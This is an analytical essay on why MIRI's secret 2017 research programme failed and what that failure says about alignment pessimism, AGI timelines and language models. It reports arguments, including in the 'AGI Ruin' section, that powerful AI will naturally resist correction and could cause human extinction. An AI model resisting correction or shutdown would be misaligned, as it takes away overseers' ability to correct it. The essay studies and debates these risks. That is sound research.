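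Yudkowsky did not mention the 2017 programme, although one exchange was on a closely related subject. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who let MIRI use his name, suggested that no one should deploy an AI without a mathematical proof that its behaviour would stay within safe limits. For example, engineers might prove that a robot butler will never leave the house. He pointed out that interval arithmetic already gives guarantees about a computer's numerical errors. Yudkowsky answered that such proofs have nothing to do with what a system is trying to achieve, and that "floating-point error" was never going to kill people.

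Omohundro also hoped that clearer representations would replace today's neural networks. Yudkowsky replied that Omohundro was "preaching to the choir", but that even neatly typed representations, if learned by a machine, would come without comments and would not match human concepts well. A proof about them might therefore not guarantee what people wanted. He added that the scenario would need a "major total shift" in machine learning.

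MIRI had spent three years looking for such a shift, partly on the basis of Yudkowsky's own ideas, so it would have been natural for him to say that the attempt had gone badly. He may have left this out because the details were private, or because he assumed his guests had read the December 2020 update. His answer does show that by then he did not expect readable parts alone to make an AI safe. He may have learned this from the programme or believed it all along.

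When another guest asked about the field, he said that almost everyone was "bouncing off the real hard problems". He made partial exceptions for Christiano, for Chris Olah's work on the insides of neural networks, and for Stuart Armstrong's work on AI that accepts being shut down. He credited people at MIRI with useful notions "here and there", such as Jessica Taylor's idea of an AI that picks at random from a range of fairly good actions instead of searching for the best one. This was older, published work, and he did not name any idea from the 2017 programme.

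### The debates with Ngo, Christiano and Shah

Bensinger described the September transcript as the "opening salvo" of a period in which MIRI would share and discuss its views much more. Over the next few months MIRI published nearly unedited records of Yudkowsky's debates with other researchers. He and Christiano argued mainly about whether AI progress would be gradual. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, two alignment researchers, pressed him on whether existing ideas could prevent a catastrophe.

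Ngo thought an AI might do useful alignment research without making long-term plans of its own. Yudkowsky replied that any AI good enough at this to save the world would be dangerous because of the power of the work itself. He compared asking for a safely weak system that could do such a task to asking for "nonwet water". Ngo also suggested an AI that only describes plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky thought this would help little, because a plan powerful enough to matter would be too complicated for people to check, and following it could cause their extinction.

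Shah agreed that AI which plans carefully for its goals is frightening, but he was more hopeful. He thought that measures like Ngo's could raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly, which might give people enough time to use a less intelligent AI to end the danger. He also thought there was a fair chance that an AI would acquire good enough goals without much work on alignment. Shah thought several imperfect measures could add up to a plan, whereas Yudkowsky wanted one that would still work against a much more powerful system.

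Shah summarised Yudkowsky's argument for a newsletter, ending with the claim that no method anyone had suggested would avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky corrected the draft in several places, but he did not add that MIRI had tried a method of its own and given it up. He also objected when Shah called this his "main argument", because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions, which were about what future AI would do. The omission is therefore weak evidence about whether MIRI's failure contributed to his pessimism.

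Yudkowsky's explanation of why MIRI was so much more pessimistic than others is more telling, because it does not depend on what happened to MIRI's research. He said that optimists describe AI too vaguely. When asked how powerful their AI is, they imagine it designing microscopic factories, but when asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. He argued that anyone who describes a single system in detail will see that it cannot be both that powerful and that harmless.

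### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He suggested that, since people could not expect to survive, they should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

He defined dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If p is the chance that humanity survives, this is

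log₂(p / (1 − p)),

and a project that doubles the odds adds one unit, or bit. Starting from a 50% chance, one bit raises it to about 67%. Starting from 0.1%, one bit raises it only to about 0.2%. The projects earn equal dignity, though the first adds 17 percentage points and the second a tenth of a point. Yudkowsky meant this to keep people working on small improvements when their chances looked terrible. It also explains why he had pushed himself hardest when the chance seemed to be about 50%, where each bit makes the most difference. He had partly burned himself out doing so and was now trying a little less hard.

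This post has the plainest admission of failure of all these texts. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI "didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't". He did not regret the attempt. He wrote that no one could be sure beforehand that the real problems would be too hard, and that without the attempt people would have died wondering whether a serious effort might have been enough. So he learned something about the difficulty of alignment from MIRI's record, but he was writing about all of MIRI's work and did not single out the programme that began in 2017.

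The date and the title confused many readers. Bensinger explained that the only jokes were the title and the last answer, in which Yudkowsky pretends it was all an April Fool's joke. MIRI had not given up on reducing the danger, and it did not require its staff to share Yudkowsky's estimate or his attitude. But the research leaders with the most influence over its decisions thought humanity's chance was very low.

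### "AGI Ruin"

Two months later Yudkowsky set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which has 43 numbered points. He argued that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because a powerful AI that goes wrong will leave no one to try again. He also argued that they have limited time, because other groups will soon be able to build equally powerful AI. In his view, the first group must therefore use its AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. He thought any AI weak enough to be safe without alignment would be too weak for this.

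He would have accepted an AGI that could do such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the problem was solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Point 42 begins "There's no plan". Yudkowsky wrote that a world that was going to survive would have had a written plan decades earlier, and that every candidate plan in our world had obvious gaping holes. In 2017, MIRI had published its own chain of steps to a good outcome, with its research supporting the last step. Yudkowsky did not mention that chain or what had become of it.

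Yudkowsky did report a different failure, saying that MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a coherent formula for corrigibility. That work was part of MIRI's older mathematical research, and he used it to support his claim that powerful AI will naturally resist correction. So he was willing to cite MIRI's failures when they helped his argument. The 2017 programme would have been poor public evidence because readers couldn't examine what MIRI had tried.

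The programme's failure still seems to have influenced the list. Several of the most important points apply only to AI built with methods like present ones. For instance, Yudkowsky wrote that "on the current optimization paradigm" no one has a general way to give a system particular inner properties, or to check that it has them. MIRI had looked for another paradigm to avoid this problem. Someone who still expected that search to succeed could have accepted these points without concluding that everyone would die.

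Another of Yudkowsky's remarks supports the idea that the end of the programme left him free to write. He complained that no one else had produced such a list, even though he had had "other things to do" for about five years, or since about 2017, when the programme began. He did not say what those things were. He had also tried several times to write a better-organised list and failed, so lack of time was not the only obstacle.

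### Soares's posts

Soares published his two posts on the central difficulties of alignment in June and July 2022. In the earlier one, he wrote that he was "not terribly happy" with the text but was releasing it because it was better than nothing. Yudkowsky had said much the same about "AGI Ruin", and MIRI had just released his unpolished draft from 2017. Within a few weeks, MIRI's leaders published three texts they thought were not good enough, which suggests they had lowered their standard for publishing.

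In his July review of other people's plans, Soares distinguished attempts to solve the hard problem from attempts to get around it. He thought Wentworth was trying to solve it, and that Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, was trying to get around it. Drexler had proposed dividing AI into separate services, none of which would pursue large goals of its own. Soares expected that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

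By that standard, MIRI's search for new foundations had also been an attempt to solve the real problem. Soares could have used it as an example of a failed attempt, but he gave his reasons for pessimism without citing it. He was reviewing work that other people still believed in, so the omission does not show that the failure had stopped mattering to him.

### The 2024 retrospective and the turn to policy

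After July 2022, MIRI sent no newsletter until April 2024. In the January 2024 retrospective, it summarised what it had been trying to tell people in 2021 and 2022. It called the situation extremely dire, mainly because people understood far too little about how to align smarter-than-human AI. It said the field had not made much progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". MIRI was thus citing its own record as a reason for pessimism, but only as part of a failure it saw across the whole field.

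MIRI said it made policy and communications its main work in 2023 because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its efforts to reach the public had gone moderately well. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that March was the magazine's most visited page for a week. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon later attended a US Senate forum, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI also mentioned that new GPT models had impressed some of its staff more than they expected.

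In September 2021 Yudkowsky had been much less interested in public opinion. When one of his guests asked whether public fear could slow AI research, he guessed that it might delay it by three months to two years, and asked what the delay would be for "if we all die at the end". He also worried that officials would respond by deciding that their own government had to build AGI first. Without a research programme he believed in, he saw little value in a short delay. By 2023 MIRI was asking for an indefinite halt, and he and Soares hoped people would use the time to make humans smarter.

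The failure of the 2017 programme can help to explain why MIRI lost hope in technical research, but not why it turned to policy when it did. MIRI had reported the failure more than two years earlier, and its leaders spent most of that time looking for other plans and explaining their views. They found a new main task only after the public and politicians had responded better than they expected. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it was more hopeful about international agreements, but only "relatively speaking". The retrospective called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and said every other known plan was even less likely to do so.

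Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change. In a note to the retrospective, she wrote that in the medium to long term MIRI could contribute more through research than through public communication. She wanted it to hire more people for experimental work and to give regulators and AI companies stronger technical arguments about the danger.

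## Whether language models played a part

A language model is a neural network that developers train, by gradient descent, to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, which runs on one, made many people take the dangers of AI seriously for the first time. MIRI's leaders had already given up on their own research before ChatGPT came out, so it was not the reason they did.

The failure could be independent of language models in three senses: it could have come before them, it could have happened even if no one had built them, or learning of it could give further reason for pessimism to someone who already knew how capable language models were.

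### The models of 2019 and 2020

MIRI reported the failure in December 2020, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. But OpenAI had already announced two of ChatGPT's forerunners, GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020.

All these models write the same way. Given the words "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. It could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of fluent English, but it often contradicted itself or strayed from the subject.

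Gwern, a writer who follows AI research closely, pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was more than ten times the size of any neural network trained before it. Like many people, Gwern had expected such a large increase in size to bring smaller returns, and was surprised when the benefits continued.

A user could often get GPT-3 to do a new task just by describing it or giving a few examples. One early user had it summarise a Wikipedia article on quantum computing for either a second-grade or an eighth-grade reader. Max Woolf, a data scientist quoted in Willison (2020), used GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write comic tweets. He found 30–40% of GPT-3's tweets usable, compared with 5–10% of GPT-2's, but added that a tool that fails most of the time is no good for a commercial product.

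After GPT-3 was announced, some people concluded that AGI was much closer than they had thought. A commenter on the LessWrong post *GPT-3 Fiction Samples* went from a 50% chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. This was only one reader, who did not work at MIRI, but MIRI's leaders could have reached a similar conclusion in the seven months between the announcement and their own update.

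Language models already existed when the programme failed, though ChatGPT had not yet been released. MIRI's disappointment with its research began before GPT-3. In December 2019, ten months after GPT-2 became public, Soares told donors that progress had been slower than expected.

### Whether a language model could refute the programme

Soares was most excited about the part of the 2017 programme that sought an alternative to gradient descent. Language models are trained by gradient descent, so their success could not show that the search was hopeless. MIRI also did not intend its new methods to compete with machine learning on efficiency, so GPT-3 did not outperform them at anything they were meant to do.

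Soares did not mention language models in the December 2020 update, and none of the three possible causes he gave for the failure concerns them. Of the three, flaws in the underlying theory is the most closely related. GPT-3 was more capable than its predecessors mainly because it was larger, which fits Charlie Steiner's suspicion that any capable system will contain an enormous amount of complicated detail. But GPT-3 shows only that size is one way to get these abilities, so it is weak evidence about a method that no one outside MIRI has seen.

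Language models could, however, make the programme less useful without refuting it. Soares wanted projects with a real chance of getting the *first* AGI systems built on alignable foundations. If developers can reach AGI by enlarging the networks they already have, they will probably do so before anyone finishes a new foundation and persuades them to adopt it. The effect of language models on the programme therefore depends mostly on how much they changed MIRI's timelines, its estimates of when AGI would arrive.

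### What moved MIRI's timelines

MIRI's senior staff had shortened their timelines well before GPT-2. In its April 2017 strategy post, MIRI gave four of the reasons:

- AI research was getting more exciting and better funded, which would attract more talented people.
- Leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal, and more researchers were willing to think about it.
- Research groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability.
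- Systems such as AlphaGo had beaten the best humans more easily than MIRI might have expected.

AlphaGo impressed MIRI because existing methods, with a lot of computing power, had gone from losing to the weakest professional Go players to dominating the strongest in a few months. MIRI did not think AlphaGo contained a large new idea, so it lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs separated AI from human ability in other areas. Many people drew much the same conclusion from GPT-3's results with text, three years after MIRI had drawn it from Go.

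In an essay that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes, Yudkowsky argued that after the next breakthrough towards AGI "we still won't know how many more breakthroughs are needed". He thought people would have to act without knowing, or wait until it was too late to help much. This is slightly at odds with the April post, in which MIRI revised its estimate because of AlphaGo. The two are compatible if an advance can show that fewer steps remain than people thought without showing how many.

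Yudkowsky already thought AGI might come quite soon. He made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in early 2017, two years before GPT-2. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the forecasting debate, he gave Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously".

In November 2018, Soares wrote that haste was essential and that many people at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress". He did not say which results had alarmed them. Language models may have contributed, since the first GPT and Google's BERT had both appeared that year. But OpenAI did not announce GPT-2 until three months later, so machine learning had already made MIRI feel short of time before the public saw the models that made the field famous.

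### What Yudkowsky and Soares said about GPT-3

In September 2021, nine months after the update, Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3 in the chat that MIRI published. A guest asked how likely a very sudden jump in AI ability was, now that systems like GPT were "touching the edges of AGI". Yudkowsky answered that it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little complexity a design needed before it began to generalise, and how fast such systems improved with more computing power.

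For years he had expected AI to make its fastest gains by rewriting itself. Now he could imagine developers getting AI to human level or somewhat beyond just by making a system bigger. He thought AI could then stay for a while at an interesting level below superintelligence, though he was not sure that would help anyone.

These remarks suggest that recent progress had made Yudkowsky more worried, but he did not mean GPT-3 in particular. Later in the chat, another guest argued that GPT would not kill everyone however much computing power it had. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 "doesn't scale", so he expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games without knowing the rules in advance. He also seemed more impressed by AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, than by GPT-3, remarking that Redwood Research had not yet shown that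 it could develop AI at the level of "even GPT-3, let alone AlphaFold 2".

Yudkowsky was more specific that December in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy about a report it had commissioned. The report estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a human brain and how much computing power it would take to train one. Its median date for AGI was around 2050. Yudkowsky objected that AGI's arrival depends on three things:

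- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building AI
- how much computing power they need, given what they know

People can plot the first on a graph, but no one can measure the second, and no one knows the third, so he thought the calculation was little help in predicting dates. He suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving "at not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". It might behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better". Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but their developers have also changed how they train them, so this is not a clean test of what he wrote.

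He did not think AGI was far away. He expected researchers to find more efficient methods, and thought that if something as wasteful as gradient descent ended the world, it would probably be "before say 2040(???)", because better methods would have replaced it by then. Given that he believed this in December 2021, he is unlikely to have abandoned his research a year earlier because he thought GPT-3 was nearly an AGI. He could still have taken GPT-3 as a sign that the field was moving faster than he had expected.

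In one of the debates MIRI published that autumn, Christiano said he did not feel that GPT-3 lacked a "core of generality", and that he expected such models to improve smoothly to human-level intelligence. He was thus more willing than Yudkowsky to believe that language models led directly to AGI, but he was also much more hopeful about the outcome.

Soares gave more weight to the kind of progress that language models represented. He gave six reasons for putting the odds of AGI by 2070 at 85%. In one, he recalled that 15 years earlier people had thought AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go, play StarCraft, help programmers or solve Winograd schemas, which require the reader to work out what a pronoun means, such as "it" in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Computers could now do all five. Language models had made two of these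 advances possible, helping programmers and solving Winograd schemas.

His other reasons were mostly broader. He noted how far AI had come since 1970, and that experts could no longer name specific remaining technical obstacles. He thought the world had looked much like this shortly before the breakthroughs in flight and nuclear power. He doubted that AGI would need as much computing power as a brain. He had also tried to adjust his beliefs until AI progress surprised him by being slow as often as by being fast, and ended up expecting a lot of rapid progress. He did not know of any project about to reach AGI, but said he would not be shocked to hear of one in 2 years, or in 10 or 20.

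Yudkowsky and Soares made these statements after they had stopped leading the 2017 programme. The statements are good evidence of what they thought in 2021, but cannot show how much GPT-3 influenced the decision in 2020.

### The decision without GPT-3

If no one had built GPT-3, and MIRI's leaders had still had their 2017 timelines in December 2020 and the same research results, would they still have judged the research too slow?

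In 2017 MIRI put a medium-to-high probability on no one having built AGI by 2035. We can represent this with a 3% chance each year that someone builds it. Counting from the end of 2020, the chance that no one has done so by the end of 2035 is

0.97¹⁵ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that GPT-3 raised the yearly chance to 5%. The chance of reaching the end of 2035 without AGI falls to

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%.

Suppose also that the leaders will continue a project only if it has at least an even chance of finishing before AGI. The chance of no AGI stays above one half for almost 23 years at 3% a year, and for between 13 and 14 years at 5%. GPT-3 therefore changes their decision only if the project needs between about 14 and 23 years. They would continue a 10-year project and drop a 40-year one with or without GPT-3.

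The 3% is a rough translation of MIRI's phrase, and the 5% and the even-odds rule are invented. MIRI had always thought its search would probably fail, so its real standard was presumably lower, which would move the range towards longer projects. But GPT-3 could have been decisive only if the programme was a fairly close case.

There is some evidence that the decision was close. Soares and others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory, and some staff stayed to rescue the work. People who thought AGI was further off might have given the programme a few more years. Soares also named MIRI's sense of how far off AGI might be as part of the reason for losing hope, so timelines of some kind affected the decision.

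There is more evidence that the results would have disappointed MIRI even without GPT-3. In December 2019, five months before GPT-3, Soares had hoped for exciting results reasonably soon, but a year later MIRI reported limited progress. If that year led him to think that the remaining work would take forty years instead of ten, he could have lost hope for that reason alone. According to MIRI, the change of direction also came partly from working arrangements it tried during the pandemic, which were unrelated to GPT-3. GPT-3 may well have brought the decision forward, but MIRI would probably have made it within a few years anyway.

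The failure depended more on machine learning as a whole than on language models. MIRI's 2017 timelines already accounted for AlphaGo and the heavy investment in AI. If neural networks had stayed as weak as they were in 2010, MIRI could have regarded the same three years of slow progress as an ordinary start to a difficult subject.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI itself turned to language models after the programme failed. On 29 November 2021 it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, to test whether training a language model to write down its thoughts would make the model easier to understand (MIRI, 2021). MIRI chose the task of running a text adventure game, which language models already did with some success. The player types what a character does, and the model, as "dungeon master", describes what happens next.

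MIRI wanted writers to produce such games along with the thoughts a human author would have while writing them. In its example, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout at breakfast. In thoughts hidden from the player, the dungeon master notes that the shout came from Morven, a hot-tempered student with power over fire who has just found a zombie. The player's roommate, Lior, recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so the dungeon master has him say he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire.

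MIRI planned to retrain a model such as GPT-3 to predict the next thought from the story so far, then predict the next passage from the story and that thought. If this worked, an untrained observer could often tell where the story was going by reading the thoughts. An operator could also change the story in a controllable way by editing a thought, for example to make a character the player's enemy.

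The model might still write sensible thoughts for reasons no one understood. MIRI acknowledged that it was leaving the network's internal workings unconstrained, and called this less ambitious than Chris Olah's attempts to read them directly. The approach was also much less ambitious than the 2017 programme. Soares said he did not have much hope in alignment plans that rely on an AI having readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about how far modern AI could be made to have them.

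The main obstacle was the amount of writing. MIRI thought it might need about 100 games of 1,000 steps each, with roughly 250 words of thoughts and 50 of story per step. That comes to 30 million words, or about 20 years of work for one skilled author. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games and $1 million for the next hundred. It hoped the money would also attract someone who could build an organisation to produce the games.

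MIRI had first tried the project privately in mid-2021. Soares thought that training a model on written thoughts might also make it more capable, for instance by keeping its stories more consistent, and MIRI's policy was to try such work in-house first. MIRI made the project public because the private attempt was too slow, others were publishing related results, and the likely gain in capability seemed modest.

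The project did not produce the dataset in time. MIRI closed it in May 2024, explaining in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that neither the dataset nor the new organisation had worked out, and that machine learning had advanced. Data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. Progress in language models did help make this project obsolete, but the project began only after the 2017 programme had failed.

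### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users within two months. In February 2023 Yudkowsky said on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, apparently about the new chatbots, that "this thing alone cannot end the world" (*Full Transcript*). He was more worried about the vast sums going into AI, some of which he thought would "end up actually accomplishing something".

According to MIRI's January 2024 retrospective, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4 surprised some of its staff. MIRI already had short timelines for AGI, but for these staff the releases were "a further pessimistic update". They now thought it more plausible that people could use few or no new algorithms to build an AGI able to destroy the world.

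This made the goal of the 2017 programme look even harder to reach. If AGI needs another major invention, researchers have a chance to make sure it is one they can align, but developers who need only enlarge their existing systems may never consider switching to a new foundation. However, MIRI drew this conclusion from models that came out roughly two years after its leaders had moved on from the programme.

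Bensinger wrote in an online discussion after GPT-4 came out that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early", for example before it could match humans in general science. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. He denied that it should make them more hopeful about alignment, because their case for its difficulty had never depended on computers being unable to understand English, since an AI can know exactly what people want and still not want it.

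MIRI took language models as bad news about timelines but not as good news about alignment, which critics may find suspicious. Bensinger reasonably answered that MIRI had already explained in its first technical agenda, in 2014, that poor language skills were not the problem. The surprise was therefore about the order in which AI would acquire its abilities, and the models did not test MIRI's view of alignment.

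In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, and one outlier answered 52. These forecasts are clearly sooner than MIRI's 2017 estimate, but the staff had changed since then, and MIRI has not published a comparable poll from 2020. The figures cannot show how much of the change came from GPT-3, GPT-4 or anything else.

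### Whether the failure is separate evidence

MIRI's disappointing results are evidence about how hard its problem was, and language models are evidence about how soon AGI will come. Someone could learn one without the other. But Soares's verdict that the programme was too slow combined difficulty and timing, so anyone who uses it as evidence has to avoid counting either one twice.

Suppose MIRI's leaders first gave the programme a 40% chance of finishing in time, then halved it to 20% because of poor results and again to 10% because of shorter timelines. An outsider hears the 10%, decides from GPT-3 that AGI is closer, and halves it once more to 5%. That last step is a mistake, because MIRI's 10% already allowed for shorter timelines. Soares did not say how much each consideration had contributed, so no outsider can separate them exactly.

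The 2021 survey of AI risk estimates shows that knowing about language models was not enough to make people as pessimistic as MIRI. In the discussion of *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger compared estimates of the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The mean was 80% at MIRI and about 28% at the other organisations that respondents named. At OpenAI it was about 21%, although the survey took place a year after GPT-3 and OpenAI's staff knew that model better than anyone.

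People who expect AI to cause a disaster may be less willing to work at OpenAI, which could explain part of the gap. The gap also does not show that the failed programme caused MIRI's pessimism, because MIRI had long been known for it. A forecaster who posted in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* guessed that people at MIRI would put the risk at about 50% on average and people elsewhere at about 10%. People at MIRI did give higher estimates, but both groups were more pessimistic than the forecaster had guessed.

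A survey in August 2020, between GPT-3 and MIRI's December update, asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. The 75 respondents gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. Only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI, so the survey is weak evidence of MIRI's views at the time.

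## What the failure shows about alignment research in general

When the 2017 programme failed, MIRI lost one of the few approaches it believed could lead to a good outcome. The failure also mattered to researchers elsewhere who were trying other approaches, because if a serious attempt had failed, perhaps alignment was too hard for them as well.

A sceptic asked online whether Yudkowsky had any reason for his near-certainty of catastrophe beyond "his own inability to find a potentially-promising solution". Someone replied that Yudkowsky had written millions of words about his other evidence. Soares also denied that his own failure explained his pessimism. But Yudkowsky cited MIRI's record in "Death with Dignity", and in its 2024 retrospective MIRI listed its own lack of progress among its reasons for alarm.

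### How much one failure can prove

Let h be the probability that someone gave, before hearing the news, to alignment being so hard that the programme had no chance. Let s be the chance that the programme would have succeeded if alignment was easier than that. After the failure, the probability that alignment is that hard becomes

h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − s)).

Someone who starts out 50% confident that the problem is unsolvable should move to about 91% after the failure if s, the programme's chance of solving a solvable problem, is 90%, because such a programme would rarely fail on a solvable problem. If s is 20%, they should move only to 56%, and if it is 5%, to 51%.

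MIRI expected its search to fail. Suppose it gave the search a 10% chance of success overall, and a 50% chance that alignment was too hard for the search to succeed. Its chance of success if alignment was not too hard was then 20%. On these invented but reasonable figures, the failure should have raised MIRI's estimate that alignment was too hard only slightly, from 50% to about 56%, even though MIRI had lost its favourite plan.

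For s to be high, the team had to be capable of solving problems of this kind, it had to have a fair trial, and its approach had to be one that works if anything does. s is the product of these three probabilities. If each is 90%, s is about 73%, and someone who started at 50% should move to 79% after the failure. If the probabilities are 50% for the team and the trial and 20% for the approach, s is 5%. Someone with moderate doubts on all three counts should therefore learn almost nothing about alignment from the failure.

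### Was the team capable?

MIRI had shown that it could do original work. *Logical Induction* gave MIRI a theory of something it had previously had no theory of, and an outside expert thought highly of the paper. MIRI also had few rivals. In a discussion of *What just happened*, Richard Ngo's 2026 retrospective on the alignment field, one commenter asked whether anyone outside MIRI had ever made a sustained, competent attempt to solve the problem.

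Proving theorems about ideal reasoners takes different skills from inventing a practical rival to gradient descent. MIRI hired strong programmers for the second task and did not require research experience. Christiano doubted that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI had funded for years, gave a more detailed criticism. She credited MIRI with solid contributions and important progress in agent foundations, but thought it had missed the chance to do much more. In her view it was something of an echo chamber, deferred too much to its founders' ideas and was poorly organised. She also thought hubris had kept it from learning enough from earlier research. When asked which research she meant, she named learning theory (how much data a learner needs), complexity theory (how much computing a problem takes) and control theory (how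 to keep a machine such as an aircraft on course).

All three would help people designing a new method of optimisation. But Kosoy was describing MIRI as a whole and did not say how the private team had worked. Her criticism is a reason to rate the team lower, but it does not show that these faults caused the programme to fail.

### Was the trial fair?

The programme ran for less than four years before MIRI cut it back. The whole research team was about 20 people at the start of 2020, and some of them worked on other things. Four years in would have been far too soon to judge neural networks. Researchers built simple ones in the 1950s, and more than half a century passed before large ones clearly beat other methods at recognising photographs.

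A commenter on *What just happened* made a similar point about theories of intelligence in general. The commenter said that only a few people, at MIRI and in universities, had come close to seriously looking for a theory as clean as those of physics, while a huge number had worked on improving deep learning.

MIRI could answer that it had a deadline, and that four years were enough to show the work would miss it. That is a good reason to stop, but it makes the failure less informative to others. The failure shows that MIRI's leaders thought this team would be too slow, but the idea could still be sound.

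MIRI may also have worked in the wrong order. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's September 2021 chat, one commenter pointed out that no one knew how to align an AI even with unlimited computing power, and wanted to solve that theoretical problem before looking for practical building blocks. MIRI was working on both at once, continuing its agent foundations research alongside the practical search. If the commenter was right, the practical search was premature, and its failure is weak evidence of what a later attempt could do with a better theory.

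### Was the approach like other people's?

Most alignment researchers study AI trained by gradient descent. MIRI's most ambitious project tried to replace neural networks with AI built without gradient descent, so researchers who want to make neural networks safe can learn very little from its failure.

MIRI had once planned to do work closer to theirs, but it set aside most of its 2016 machine learning agenda when the people who would have done it left. One of them wrote in 2021 that the reasons for leaving were personal and "not in any way an indictment of MIRI". MIRI had hardly tried that agenda, so it had no failure to report on it.

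MIRI's defenders could say that every approach will eventually meet the same central problem. One participant in the 2021 discussion compared Yudkowsky to someone who wants to cure ageing and finds that all his new allies are working on radiotherapy for cancer. Radiotherapy may work well, but the patients will still grow old. Another participant, Vaniver, imagined people trying to build a bridge to the Moon. They can make real progress by developing stronger metals and still fail because the Moon moves relative to the Earth.

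If this comparison holds, a failure on the central problem of alignment is a warning to everyone in the field. But the case for the comparison has to come from other arguments, such as Soares's argument about a sharp left turn. The failure of MIRI's programme does not show that other researchers' approaches cannot work.

Other approaches may also look better than MIRI's only because no one has examined them as closely. Wei Dai, who helped to start the line of decision theory that MIRI pursued, raised this worry about an assessment that preferred Christiano's approach to MIRI's mathematics. Dai, an outsider who could judge only from what was online, thought that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much public discussion as Christiano's. People at MIRI and elsewhere had looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their criticisms. Similarly, the 2017 programme's failure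 does not necessarily make it worse than approaches that have never been tested.

The failure is most relevant to people who hope for a simple theory of intelligence. In the discussion of *What just happened*, a sceptic argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for such a theory, and that any attempt at one will depend on wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same of motion before Newton, of life before Darwin and of mathematical thinking before Turing. Subjects that have a simple theory look just as messy as those that don't until someone finds it. He conceded that some subjects have stayed messy.

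MIRI's failure is weak evidence for the sceptic's view. The sceptic would have predicted it, but Ngo would also expect most attempts to fail before one succeeds.

### How secrecy weakens the evidence

MIRI has not published the details needed to settle these questions. Soares could not say how much of the failure came from poor execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flawed theory, and outsiders know far less than he did.

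In most sciences, other teams can repeat failed work to help find out whether the idea was wrong or the execution was poor. If a sound idea of this kind fails half the time because of poor execution, then poor execution is still a very plausible explanation after one failure. But if four other teams independently tried the published design, a sound idea would fail all four times only once in 16. Another team might also spot the mistake and fix it. No one outside MIRI could repeat or fix the 2017 programme, so it has still been tried only once.

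One commenter in 2021 thought such secrecy made sense only for an institute that intended to solve alignment and build the AI by itself. Otherwise, the people who built it would need to know what MIRI had learned. Soares had planned to tell them once the ideas were clear enough, and feared that publishing sooner would help people build dangerous AI. Since the ideas never reached that stage, outsiders received neither the results nor an account of what had gone wrong.

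Charity reviewers faced the problem while the research was under way. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who published a yearly review of AI safety charities, tried to compare each charity's output with its spending. Even in 2017, when MIRI published more, Larks found the quality of its abstract work hard to judge independently. In that year's review, Larks called MIRI a "long-shot bet" that its view of the world was correct, and "basically irreplaceable" for anyone who shared that view.

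Larks used the same basic method in the 2020 and 2021 reviews, but it works only when there is output to measure. Larks recognised this and asked how anyone should evaluate research that a charity has good reason to keep private. Donors who ignore such research will undervalue a careful charity, but assuming it is good can leave them fooled by one that is achieving nothing. MIRI's December 2020 admission partly solved this problem for donors, though it came after the money was gone.

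The admission is believable, because MIRI had good reason to want its donors to think the research was going well. One defender, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, thought MIRI deserved credit for admitting the failure. He recalled a much older prediction by Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, that a small, careful team would be able to abandon a design it could not show to be safe, and he thought MIRI had done roughly that. The admission does not explain why the research failed, however.

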